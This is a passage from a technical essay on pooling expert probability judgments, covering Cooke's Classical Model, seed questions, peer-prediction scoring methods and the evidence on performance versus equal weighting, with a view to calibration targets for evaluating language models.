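On extinction from AI, the two groups in the tournament clearly had incompatible models, so the choice depends on the third step. Hadshar and the institute found that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. A pooled probability would be enough for that decision. But a policy that is justified only if the risk exceeds 1% would be justified at the experts' 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A model that advises on such a policy should give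 both figures and attribute each to its group.

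## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The result of a linear pool can depend heavily on the weights. In the ten-expert example, the pooled probability is 0.48 if everyone counts equally and 0.2 if only the three dissenters count. The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, sets the weights by the experts' scores on seed questions, whose answers the analyst can check. Weighting experts this way makes sense only if those who judge uncertainty well on the seed questions also do so on the contested one.

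### The statistical accuracy score

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are correct, 5% of true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it. The analyst counts how many true values fell into each bin and compares the observed shares s₁ to s₄ with the expected shares p₁ to p₄, which are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch as

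T = 2N × Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, and an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were all correct would get a T at least this large by chance. This is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test, which analysts look up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) says this assumption is often implausible.

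Suppose experts A and B answer ten seed questions. A's 90% ranges contain eight of the true values and B's contain only four. For A,

T = 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) ≈ 0.89

and for B,

T = 20 × (2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)) ≈ 15.0

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| T | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
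| Information score (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Share of the weight, without a cut-off | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A's 0.83 is the best possible score with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer bin. An expert needs at least 20 questions to score 1.

Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts shouldn't give much importance to differences between good calibration scores. They imagine two experts who give the same 90% ranges on ten questions. The first has counts of 1, 4, 4, 1. The second differs only in getting four medians exactly right. The model counts a true value equal to the median as lying below it, so her counts are 1, 6, 2, 1 and her score is 0.39. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated. But the model weights experts in proportion to their scores, so if the two had equal information scores, the one with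 the better medians would get less than half the other's weight.

### From scores to weights

Statistical accuracy alone would be a poor basis for weights, since an expert could do well with ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10% on each side. If rₖ is the fraction of this interval that lies in an expert's bin k, the information score for that question is

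I = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

An expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval scores zero. The expert's overall information score is the average over the questions.

Suppose the questions ask for percentages and the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles gets an information score of 0.55, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. An expert who gives 15, 17 and 75 also gets 1.15, even though this 90% range is three times as wide as 40 to 60. The score is that high because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score doesn't depend on where the true value falls within the interval, so an expert can raise it by giving three values close together.

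The weight of an expert is the product of the two scores, provided that the statistical accuracy score reaches a cut-off α:

w = accuracy × I if accuracy ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. In the example, B's distributions are twice as informative as A's, but B still gets only 0.4% of the weight. To match A's weight, B would need an information score about 460 times A's. Among 322 experts in studies before 2006, Hanea and Nane found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81, so the highest was only about 15 times the lowest. Differences in information can therefore determine which of two similarly accurate experts gets more weight, but they are too small to make up for poor accuracy.

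The analyst can fix the cut-off in advance but usually tests several. Each expert's statistical accuracy score is tried as the cut-off, and the experts who reach it are pooled. The analyst scores each pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, then chooses the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and information. Any cut-off above 0.002 gives B a weight of zero.

This optimisation can remove good experts too. The *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes a panel of 11 experts on the possible invasion of Lake Erie by Asian carp. Nine passed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, but the optimised pool gave all the weight to one expert, whose accuracy score was 0.76. Hanea and Nane stress that experts with zero weight still have value, because their answers help to set the intervals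 and usually duplicate what the weighted experts contribute. On a contested question, however, those answers may contain the opposing view. An evaluator who used the optimised pool as a target would then train a model toward one expert's opinion while presenting it as the panel's.

### Choosing seed questions

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they come from the same subject as the question of interest and whether anyone knows the answer yet. For the trial of carboxymethylcellulose, the options might look like this:

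| Type of seed question | Possible example | How desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, answer not yet known | The result of a short trial of the additive that will report next month | Most desirable |
| Same subject, answer already known | Calprotectin levels in an unpublished trial of the additive | Reasonable |
| Related subject, answer not yet known | The result of a forthcoming trial of another thickener | Reasonable |
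| Related subject, answer already known | Calprotectin levels in an old trial of another thickener | Last resort |

The best questions are about results that nobody has seen, because no expert can remember them or look them up. Analysts can find such questions by asking for the publication dates of official statistics or by contacting teams whose trials are nearly finished. The carp analysts used 15 questions, including ones about the biomass of several fish species in Lake Erie in 2011, the share of fish in the diet of smallmouth bass, and the weight of Asian carp caught in two stretches of river in 2012. Hanea and Nane advise consulting a couple of specialists when writing the questions. Those specialists can't join the panel, and the evidence summary that the experts receive mustn't contain the answers.

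The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend, from experience rather than studies, at least 15 for a panel that meets for a day or more and has no more than 35 questions of interest. With ten questions, the distribution of T is still far from the chi-square curve, which is another reason to treat the scores as rough. If some experts skip questions, the analyst must adjust the scores, because errors are easier to detect over more questions. One carp expert answered only 11 of the 15 questions, so the analysts scored everyone as if there had been 11, which raised the leading expert's score from 0.66 to 0.76.

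Seed questions that test memory can produce absurd scores. Suppose an expert remembers all ten answers exactly and gives them as her medians. All ten true values then count as lying in the second bin, so T is 16.0 and her score is 0.001, lower than B's. Even without this quirk, a high score would show that she remembers published figures. The contested question requires her to judge something that nobody has measured, often by combining several sources of uncertainty, and seed questions should require the same.

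Seed questions too far from the subject of the claim can shift weight to the wrong experts. Suppose the seven experts who give the claim a probability of 0.6 run dietary trials, the three who give it 0.2 study gut mucus, and all the seed questions are about dietary trials. The trialists will probably score better. If they get all the weight, the pooled probability rises from 0.48 to 0.6, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether the additive causes inflammation. Balancing the seed questions across subjects would help, as would using separate panels for separate subjects. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how well experts' skill in one subject carries over to a neighbouring one.

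If the panel will give percentiles for the contested question, the seed questions should ask for percentiles too. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who did better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

### Is the score proper?

According to Calleo, critics of the Classical Model object that its accuracy score isn't a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, which is proper, is calculated for each answer separately, whereas the Classical Model's score depends only on counts over the whole set of questions, which an expert can manipulate.

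Suppose an expert answering ten questions knows only the plausible limits of each quantity. She puts all three percentiles above the plausible values on one question and below them on another, so one true value falls in the lowest bin and one in the highest. On four questions she sets the 5th percentile and the median so that all the plausible values lie between them, and on the last four she does the same with the median and the 95th percentile. Her counts are certain to be 1, 4, 4, 1, and she gets the top score of 0.83. An honest expert whose probabilities were all correct would average about 0.44, because chance would usually move the counts away from the ideal.

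Cooke replies that the combined score, with its cut-off, is proper in the long run for average probabilities. If the true values keep falling into an expert's bins in the wrong proportions, T grows with the number of questions and her accuracy score shrinks towards zero. For example, if B's proportions stayed the same over twenty questions, the score would drop from 0.002 to about 0.000001. If the proportions are right, T stays in the same range however many questions there are. An information score can't grow without limit, so it can't offset an accuracy score that keeps shrinking. An expert who habitually gives narrow ranges to look knowledgeable will therefore eventually get less weight.

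This answers the criticism only in part. Cooke's proof assumes that true values fall into the bins independently and with the same probabilities on every question, and the manipulative expert deliberately violates that assumption. With 100 questions, she could get 5, 45, 45 and 5 true values in the four bins and score a perfect 1. In practice, an analyst who read her answers would notice that they were nonsense. The weakness matters more if developers apply the same weights to language models and optimise the models for the score, since optimisation could produce such patterns without anyone intending it. Whether the weights improve real panels' judgements is a separate question from whether the score is proper.

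### Predicting another group's forecasts

Some contested questions have no usable seed questions. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding people for answers that nobody can check. Most of these methods compare each person's answers with other people's.

Reciprocal scoring, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used, rewards forecasters for accurately predicting other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person more the smaller the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If a forecaster thinks the other team is careful and unbiased, her best guess of its median is her own best guess of the truth.

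Their model shows what happens if she doesn't think so. Suppose she cares about the truth with strength t and about the prize with strength m. Her own credence is q, and she expects the others to average g. Her best forecast is then

f = (t × q + m × g) / (t + m)

If she expects the others' average forecast to match her credence, q and g are equal and she states her credence. But suppose she is one of the three dissenters at 0.2, expects the others to average 0.6, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best forecast is then (0.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.5. On a contested question, reciprocal scoring can reward a minority for stating the majority's view. The tournament reduced this problem by asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts.

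Karger and colleagues discuss several other ways the method could fail. If forecasters expect everyone else to submit the same lazy guess, their best answer is to submit it too. The researchers' solution is to include at least one forecaster whom everybody knows to be diligent. A forecaster may also ignore evidence that she thinks the other team hasn't seen. The researchers answer that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the evidence must also change the team's median, so whoever finds it has to persuade many of the others.

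The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. They told one group that they would score its forecasts against the real outcomes, a second that they would compare its forecasts with those of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that they would not score its forecasts. On a standardised measure of the error in people's medians, where lower is better, the groups' typical scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, in that order. On a measure that used all five percentiles people gave, they were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32. Reciprocal scoring therefore achieved almost all the benefit of real outcomes for the medians but only about two-thirds of it for whole distributions, which a reference distribution requires.

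Lehmann notes that these participants predicted superforecasters, not each other. They may have assumed that superforecasters were usually right, in which case predicting them was much like predicting the truth. Members of two rival scientific camps make no such assumption about each other. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. Lehmann describes the teams' medians as relatively similar, which is encouraging about consistency, but nobody can check the estimates for policies that were not adopted.

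An evaluator might instead weight people's forecasts by how well they predict others' forecasts. In the existential risk tournament, this would have greatly changed the result. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' views put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. Another explanation is that people tend to assume others share their views. If so, people whose own forecasts are close to the median will predict it better than people whose forecasts are far from it, regardless of who is right about extinction. Weighting by this score could therefore penalise views just for being unusual.

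### Bayesian truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to avoid rewarding conformity. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

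answer score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

If 30% of a panel rejects a claim and panelists typically predicted that 10% would, those who reject it score ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.1. Those who accept it score ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ −0.25, even though they are the majority.

This rule rewards honesty because people's own opinions affect their estimates of how common those opinions are. A toxicologist who has concluded that an additive is harmful has some reason to think that the evidence leads others to the same conclusion. She therefore expects her view to be more common than those who disagree with her expect, and more common than the average prediction. The argument assumes that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and answers honestly. It also requires many respondents, although later versions work with as few as two or three. Lehmann notes that people in public datasets often start from very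 different priors, and that groups can sometimes earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers.

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, prove that under these assumptions, with an infinitely large population, the scores rank people by the probability they gave to the true state of the world. In their model, the "state of the world" is the distribution of opinions in the population, so the scores identify the people who best anticipated what others think. This method can find the best judges of the claim itself without seed questions only if the distribution of opinions reveals whether the claim is true.

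Most tests of truth serum haven't tested the formula, because the researchers just told people that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann finds that this assurance works quite well. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the donation was real. Those told that honest answers would earn the most said they would donate 47%. In another experiment, people received no such assurance but saw their scores after each question, and they gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names. These results concern honesty about oneself. An overconfident toxicologist may be honest, and truth serum gives her no feedback on whether her ranges are too narrow.

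The surprisingly popular method asks the same two questions but uses the replies to choose an answer instead of rewarding people. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because it is a large, famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia weren't the capital and 90% would if it were. People who know these two figures but are unsure of the answer will predict a share between them. The actual share is 60%, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method correctly chooses it.

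Across 490 items, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The method also helped art professionals, who tend to underestimate expensive works. A typical professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%. It also agreed with the truth better than a majority vote did when dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant.

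The method works when a minority knows something the majority doesn't and realises that the majority is unaware of it. Scientists in a long-running dispute have usually heard each other's arguments and know roughly how many people are on each side. If 70% of them accept a claim and they predict 70%, neither answer is surprisingly popular. On a panel of ten, one person can reverse the result. If seven accept the claim and the average prediction is 75%, the method chooses "no", but if an eighth accepts it, the method chooses "yes". The method produces an answer, not a probability, so it can't supply a calibration target by itself. Prelec and colleagues also warn that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong.

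Lehmann concludes that the evidence for all these methods is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, and suggests a simpler option for questions that might be settled. The organisers can promise to apply a proper scoring rule to whichever questions are settled. If a question has a 10% chance of being settled, regardless of what the answer is, the expected Brier penalty is a tenth of what it would be if settlement were certain, and experts still minimise it by stating their true credences. The incentive is weak, since an expert with a credence of 0.5 who says 0.6 adds only 0.001 to her expected penalty. It also fails for questions such as human extinction, because no one would be alive to be rewarded for predicting it.

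## Does weighting experts by performance beat treating them equally?

Performance weighting takes more work than equal weighting, because organisers must find seed questions and experts must answer them. The extra work is worthwhile only if the weighted pool beats a plain average on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about whether it does, although most of them have analysed the same collection of panels.

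### Early wins and the first challenge

The earliest tests scored each pool on the same seed questions used to set its weights, and performance weighting easily beat equal weighting. Colson and Cooke repeated this kind of test on 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, and performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33. Its combined score, which multiplies statistical accuracy by information, was typically 3.4 times as high. But this kind of test favors performance weighting, because the Classical Model picks the cut-off that gives its pool the best score on those same questions.

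Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008. As Colson and Cooke describe his test, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used the reweighted pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of the 14 panels he examined, and luck alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 panels and found performance weighting significantly better, but a year later they found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke object that Lin and Cheng's program gave scores very different from earlier published ones.

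Cooke also thinks that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting, because the weights then shift towards experts who did badly on the missing question. In his example, one expert always gives heads a probability of 0.8, another always gives it 0.2, and their weights depend on how well they predicted the coin tosses so far. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weights and their pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pooled probability of the missing tail is only 0.32. Whichever toss we remove, its actual result gets the same 0.32. Over all ten tosses, performance weighting therefore gives the actual results about 1% of the probability that equal weighting does.

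This example is less damaging to Clemen's test than it looks, because it assumes an exactly even split. If the fair coin had landed heads seven times and tails three times, the test would have favoured performance weighting by a factor of 1.6, even though equal weighting gives the correct probability. Averaged over all possible results, the test's logarithmic score is an unbiased estimate of how a pool weighted on nine tosses would do on a tenth. Clemen's test was noisy, but the coin example doesn't prove that it was biased.

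### Holding back several questions at once

Later researchers split the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set, on which they compare the pools. A small training set gives unreliable weights, and a small test set makes differences between the pools hard to detect. Eggstaff and colleagues ran every possible split instead of choosing one, which meant 1,022 splits for a panel with ten seed questions.

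Colson and Cooke chose training sets with 80% of the questions because the resulting weights resemble those of the full study. A panel with ten questions has 45 possible training sets of eight. They calculated weights from each set, scored the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools on the other two questions, and averaged the results. Cooke and colleagues later applied the same procedure to 49 panels.

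| Test | Panels | Questions held back | Where performance weighting did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | One at a time | 9 panels |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | 28 | One at a time | Significantly better overall |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | Every possible split | 45 panels |
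| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | A fifth | 26 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 49 | A fifth | 42 panels |

If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win in at least 26 of 33 panels about once in 1,000 tries, and in at least 42 of 49 less than once in five million. The result doesn't depend on using 80% of the questions for training. When training sets had at least half the questions, performance weighting won in 22 to 26 of the 33 panels. But its advantage was much smaller on the remaining questions than on those used to set the weights. Its combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weighting on the remaining questions, compared with 3.4 times on the training questions. In the 49 panels, it was 1.63 times that of equal weighting on the remaining questions.

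The odds against luck are probably less extreme than these figures suggest. The 49 panels include the earlier 33, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Some panels also closely resemble each other. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists the panels' subjects, and eight of the 33 were small panels on whether grants had increased children's health insurance or reduced childhood obesity. Performance weighting won all eight. It won 18 of the other 25, which would happen by luck about 2% of the time. Cooke, who invented the method, also wrote or co-wrote three of the tests in the table. The evidence still favours performance weighting, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be more useful than another dozen panels.

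Performance weighting is also less accurate than equal weighting, even though it scores higher overall. On the held-back questions in the 49 panels, its mean statistical accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. An expert whose probabilities were all correct would average about 0.56 on a two-question test, so equal weighting is close to the ideal. Performance weighting makes up for this with distributions that contain about twice as much information, which roughly means that its 90% ranges are half as wide. Multiplying that by its accuracy, which is about 0.8 times that of equal weighting, gives a combined score about 1.6 times as high.

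Whether to accept slightly worse accuracy for a much narrower range depends on how someone will use the distribution. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall may accept that trade, but an evaluator checking whether a model is overconfident needs a reference distribution of the right width. If it is too narrow, a model with reasonable uncertainty will look underconfident, and training would then remove that uncertainty.

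### Do experts differ by more than luck?

If every expert on a panel were equally skilled, differences in their scores would come from luck, and weighting by those scores would only add noise. Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts are equally skilled by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each seed question, so that each "scrambled expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If skill doesn't differ, the real panels should look like the scrambled ones.

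Scrambling can lower the mean statistical accuracy score when experts differ in skill. Experts A and B from the earlier example, with eight and four hits out of ten, have a mean score of 0.42. An even scramble would produce two experts with six hits each. Both would score about 0.10, so the mean would drop to about 0.10.

The real panels had higher average accuracy than the typical scrambled panel in 42 of the 49 cases. In 20 cases, the real average was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled ones, compared with the two or three cases expected by chance. Panels with more seed questions tended to show larger differences between experts. So experts seem to differ in how well they judge uncertainty, at least within a set of seed questions.

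Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of panels, the experts might not differ in skill. They add up the 49 panels' p-values for average accuracy, where each p-value is the share of scrambled panels that did better than the real one. They read the total, 10.6, as the expected number of panels where they would be wrong to say that experts differ. But a p-value isn't the probability that the experts are equally skilled. When experts are equally skilled, p-values average 0.5, so a total of 10.6 is compatible with about 21 such panels, or over two-fifths, which is about twice their estimate.

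They also argue that the scrambling test refutes the assumption behind equal weighting. This goes too far, because experts can differ in skill even when ten or twenty questions are too few to measure the difference. If the measured weights are noisy, their errors can outweigh the benefit of favouring better experts. A plain average may also do better because experts' mistakes partly cancel out. The scrambling test shows that experts differ in skill, but only the tests on held-back questions show whether performance weights capture those differences.

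### Judging the method by its own score

Most of these comparisons use the Classical Model's own combined score, which favors that model. Under this score, doubling the information makes up for halving the accuracy, a trade-off that others may not accept. Clemen proposed instead checking how close the pools' medians come to the true values, which the weights aren't directly based on.

Performance weighting still does better on this measure, but by less. In Cooke and colleagues' comparison, the simple average of the experts' medians had 1.46 times the error of the equal-weight pool's median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's. The equal-weight median was therefore typically 13% further from the truth than the performance-weighted one. They tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them, so the real advantage may be smaller. Eggstaff and colleagues tested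 the weights on held-back questions, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few hundred questions in many different splits, so they are no stronger evidence than the 62 studies they come from.

An analyst could also weight experts by their total score on the seed questions under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Cooke opposes this because an expert who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss gets the same total whether a coin lands heads 50 times out of 100 or every time, so the total can't be used to tell that her probabilities were wrong. That is true of a single expert's score, but an analyst choosing weights compares experts. After 100 heads, anyone who had given heads a higher probability would have a better total and get more weight. A proper score is therefore a reasonable neutral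 test of which pool is better, even if it is a poor way to detect miscalibration.

### The ice-sheet elicitation

Performance weights can also be very unstable, even in a large and well-resourced study. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used the Classical Model to estimate how much melting ice sheets could raise the sea. Experts gave distributions for snow and ice accumulation, ice discharge and surface runoff for each of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The projections run to 2300 and assume that warming stabilises at either 2 °C or 5 °C (Resources, *iceman cometh*).

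With 5 °C of warming, the combined distribution gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets would add more than 7.5 metres to sea level by 2200, because ice in both West and East Antarctica could become unstable. Bamber and colleagues also allowed for several processes going badly together, which raised the estimates by roughly 15%. They concluded that planners should consider a sea-level rise of more than 2 metres this century. These results matter for coastal cities and depend heavily on the upper tail of the distribution.

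Cooke and colleagues use the same panel to show the limits of their tests. It had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions for training. Twelve of the experts never received any weight. Of the eight who did, seven had a weight of 0 in some splits and 1 in others. So leaving out three of the 16 questions could shift all the weight from one expert to another. If one expert's 95th percentile were 3 metres and another's 9 metres, the upper end of the target could triple depending on which seed questions the analysts asked. With equal weights, every expert's share would stay at 5%.

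Cooke and colleagues accept that the held-back questions support the method in general but not any specific set of weights. That is a serious limitation for an evaluator, who has to use a specific set. For example, Colson and Cooke tested an earlier ice-sheet panel with ten experts and 11 seed questions. The performance-weighted pool scored about 2.5 times as high as the equal-weight pool on the questions that set the weights, but 12% lower than the equal-weight pool when they held back a fifth of the questions.

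In *Cooke's Classical Model* (2025), de Nooy removed experts or seed questions from 49 studies and measured how much the pools' accuracy scores changed. The optimised pools, which use the cut-off that maximises their own score, were among the more stable. But a pool's score can stay the same while its weight moves from one accurate expert to another with a different view. An evaluator who needs a stable target should therefore also check how much these removals change the pooled distribution for the contested question.

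### Seed questions that share a cause

Seed questions may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose all ten seed questions for the panel on carboxymethylcellulose ask about calprotectin levels, and the laboratories used a test that reads too high. Every expert who didn't anticipate this will give estimates that are too low on most of the questions. The accuracy score counts these as separate mistakes, although they all come from one wrong assumption about the test.

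Calleo measured this effect in simulations. With 20 independent seed questions, about 4% of experts whose probabilities were correct failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. When the questions were strongly related, about 25% failed. The failure rate rose to 68% with 100 related questions, because the test treated each one as new evidence. The problem was worst for experts who were accurate but knew less about the subject, since a shared surprise affected more of their answers.

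Real seed questions are often related in this way. Calleo examined three panels whose seed questions covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods. Under the main assumptions, the 21 questions in a study of political violence and the 20 in a study of oil markets and economic growth each provided about as much evidence as 11 independent questions. A third panel's 18 questions were equivalent to about 13. These figures are rough, because a shared surprise and a bias that all the experts have look the same in the data. The figure for the oil study ranged from about 8 to 14 depending on the assumptions.

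Small corrections can change the weights. Calleo rescored 45 published studies, counting every five seed questions as four. In 29% of the studies, more than 5% of the total weight moved to different experts. In the oil study, the original scores gave one expert all the weight, while the corrected scores gave that expert 84% and another expert the rest.

Related questions also make tests on held-back questions less reliable. If a random split puts some calprotectin questions in the training set and others in the test set, the same faulty laboratory test affects both. Experts who happened to expect high readings will do well on both sets, and performance weighting will look better than it would on a new subject. Calleo recommends keeping related questions together in the split. Nobody has rerun the comparison of 49 panels this way, so some of performance weighting's 42 wins may come from unexpected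 results that affected both training and test questions.

### Softer weights

Calleo's simulations also compared optimised weights with un-optimised ones, which have no cut-off and weight every expert in proportion to their combined score. Each simulated panel had eight experts and 20 seed questions. Four of the experts were miscalibrated in one version and two in the other. Calleo then scored the pools on 40 new questions, using a proper scoring rule for percentiles that is unrelated to the Classical Model.

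| | Un-optimised weights | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty compared with equal weighting | 13–19% lower | From 6% lower to 1% higher |
| Number of experts who effectively share the weight | About 3 to 5 | About 1.2 to 1.5 |

The un-optimised weights clearly beat equal weighting, but the optimised weights did little or no better than it. This makes sense because a pool needs more than one good expert to benefit from averaging their errors. Surprisingly, correcting the scores for related questions didn't improve the pools and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected scores penalised every expert too much, but they penalised the experts who were actually miscalibrated the most.

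Calleo simulated the experts behind these results and kept each one's skill the same on the new questions, which guarantees that past performance predicts future performance. Colson and Cooke tested real panels on held-back questions, but they used optimised weights, so their tests can't show whether un-optimised weights would have done better. Anyone with the data from the 49 panels could find out fairly easily.

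### From seed questions to the real question

Even a perfect test on held-back seed questions wouldn't show whether experts' skill carries over to the question of interest, because analysts seldom learn the answer to that question. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the questions of interest if something specific to the seed questions causes the differences between experts. The scrambling test has the same limitation because it uses only seed questions.

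Forecasting tournaments offer the best evidence that skill can carry over to new questions. The Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year tournament on current events organised by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, picked a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people based on their past accuracy. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving 98% of the participants zero weight, and they see the team's success as support for performance weighting in general. But tournament forecasters answer many questions that are settled within months, and the new questions resemble the old ones. An expert panel has perhaps 15 seed questions, and the contested claim may be quite unlike them.

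The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked questions more like the contested ones considered here, and its results gave less support for weighting experts by performance. Participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so weighting them by accuracy would have had little systematic effect on the pooled probability of human extinction.

There is another reason to doubt that performance weights can show which scientific camp is right. Most experts' ranges are too narrow, so high weights go largely to people who admit enough uncertainty. That trait is valuable and probably carries over to new questions better than knowledge of particular facts does. But if one camp believes that the additive thins the gut's mucus and the other doesn't, the width of their past ranges is only weak evidence about which is right. The 13% difference in the accuracy of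 the medians suggests that performance weighting also improves the centre of a distribution, though only modestly.

Seed questions closer to the dispute would help. Besides general questions about dietary trials, an analyst could ask both camps to predict the results of a forthcoming laboratory study of mucus thickness. If one camp's predictions were consistently better, its members would deserve more weight on the contested claim too, because the questions would have tested the theory that divides the camps.

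### A Bayesian alternative

Wilson and colleagues avoid seed questions in the Bayesian method described earlier. They object that good seed questions are hard to find, take up experts' time, and often give all the weight to one person. They also think it is unrealistic to assume that experts who have read the same evidence are independent.

Wilson and colleagues tested their method on the 45 older panels in the TU Delft database. Given the results, the probability that it has a better average logarithmic score than equal weighting was 0.999. The probability that it beats the Classical Model was only 0.66, so it's unclear which of those two is better. Sorting the experts into groups might have improved their method further, but they didn't do that for this test. On the other hand, they tested the Classical Model by leaving out one question at a time, which Cooke considers unfair to it.

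To show how the Bayesian method limits the influence of a large camp, Wilson and colleagues use an example in which ten experts estimate the probability that a pump will fail in a flood. Eight reason in similar ways and give probabilities between 0.33 and 0.49. The other two reason differently and give 0.09 and 0.11. Equal weighting gives 0.35, while the Bayesian method gives 0.30 because it treats the eight similar answers as partly repeating each other. This adjustment would be a mistake if the eight had reached similar answers from separate evidence, so the analyst has to read their reasons carefully.

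Any method that performs as well as the Classical Model without seed questions weakens the case for collecting them. But seed questions also show whether any expert's ranges, or the pooled ranges, contain the truth about as often as they should, which the Bayesian method can't show. An evaluator may want that check even if every expert ends up with the same weight.

### Which weights to use

The quality of the best expert is the strongest known predictor of whether performance weighting will help. In the 49 panels, performance weighting's combined score was typically 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's statistical accuracy score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times otherwise. The number of experts made little difference. The advantage was also larger when one expert received all the weight (2.0 times) than when several shared it (1.4 times). This is a drawback on contested questions,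 because giving one expert all the weight discards the other experts' views.

Equal weighting therefore seems the better default for a calibration target on a contested question. It is slightly more accurate, if less informative, and no single seed question can remove a camp from the pool. The choice should change with the circumstances:

| Situation | Suggested weights |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about ten seed questions, or none close to the contested claim | Equal |
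| Seed questions that test only one camp's speciality | Equal |
| One camp much larger than another, with members who rely on the same evidence | Bayesian method, with experts grouped by their reasons |
| At least 15 varied seed questions close to the claim, and better results than equal weighting on held-back questions | Un-optimised performance weights, reported next to the equal-weight result |
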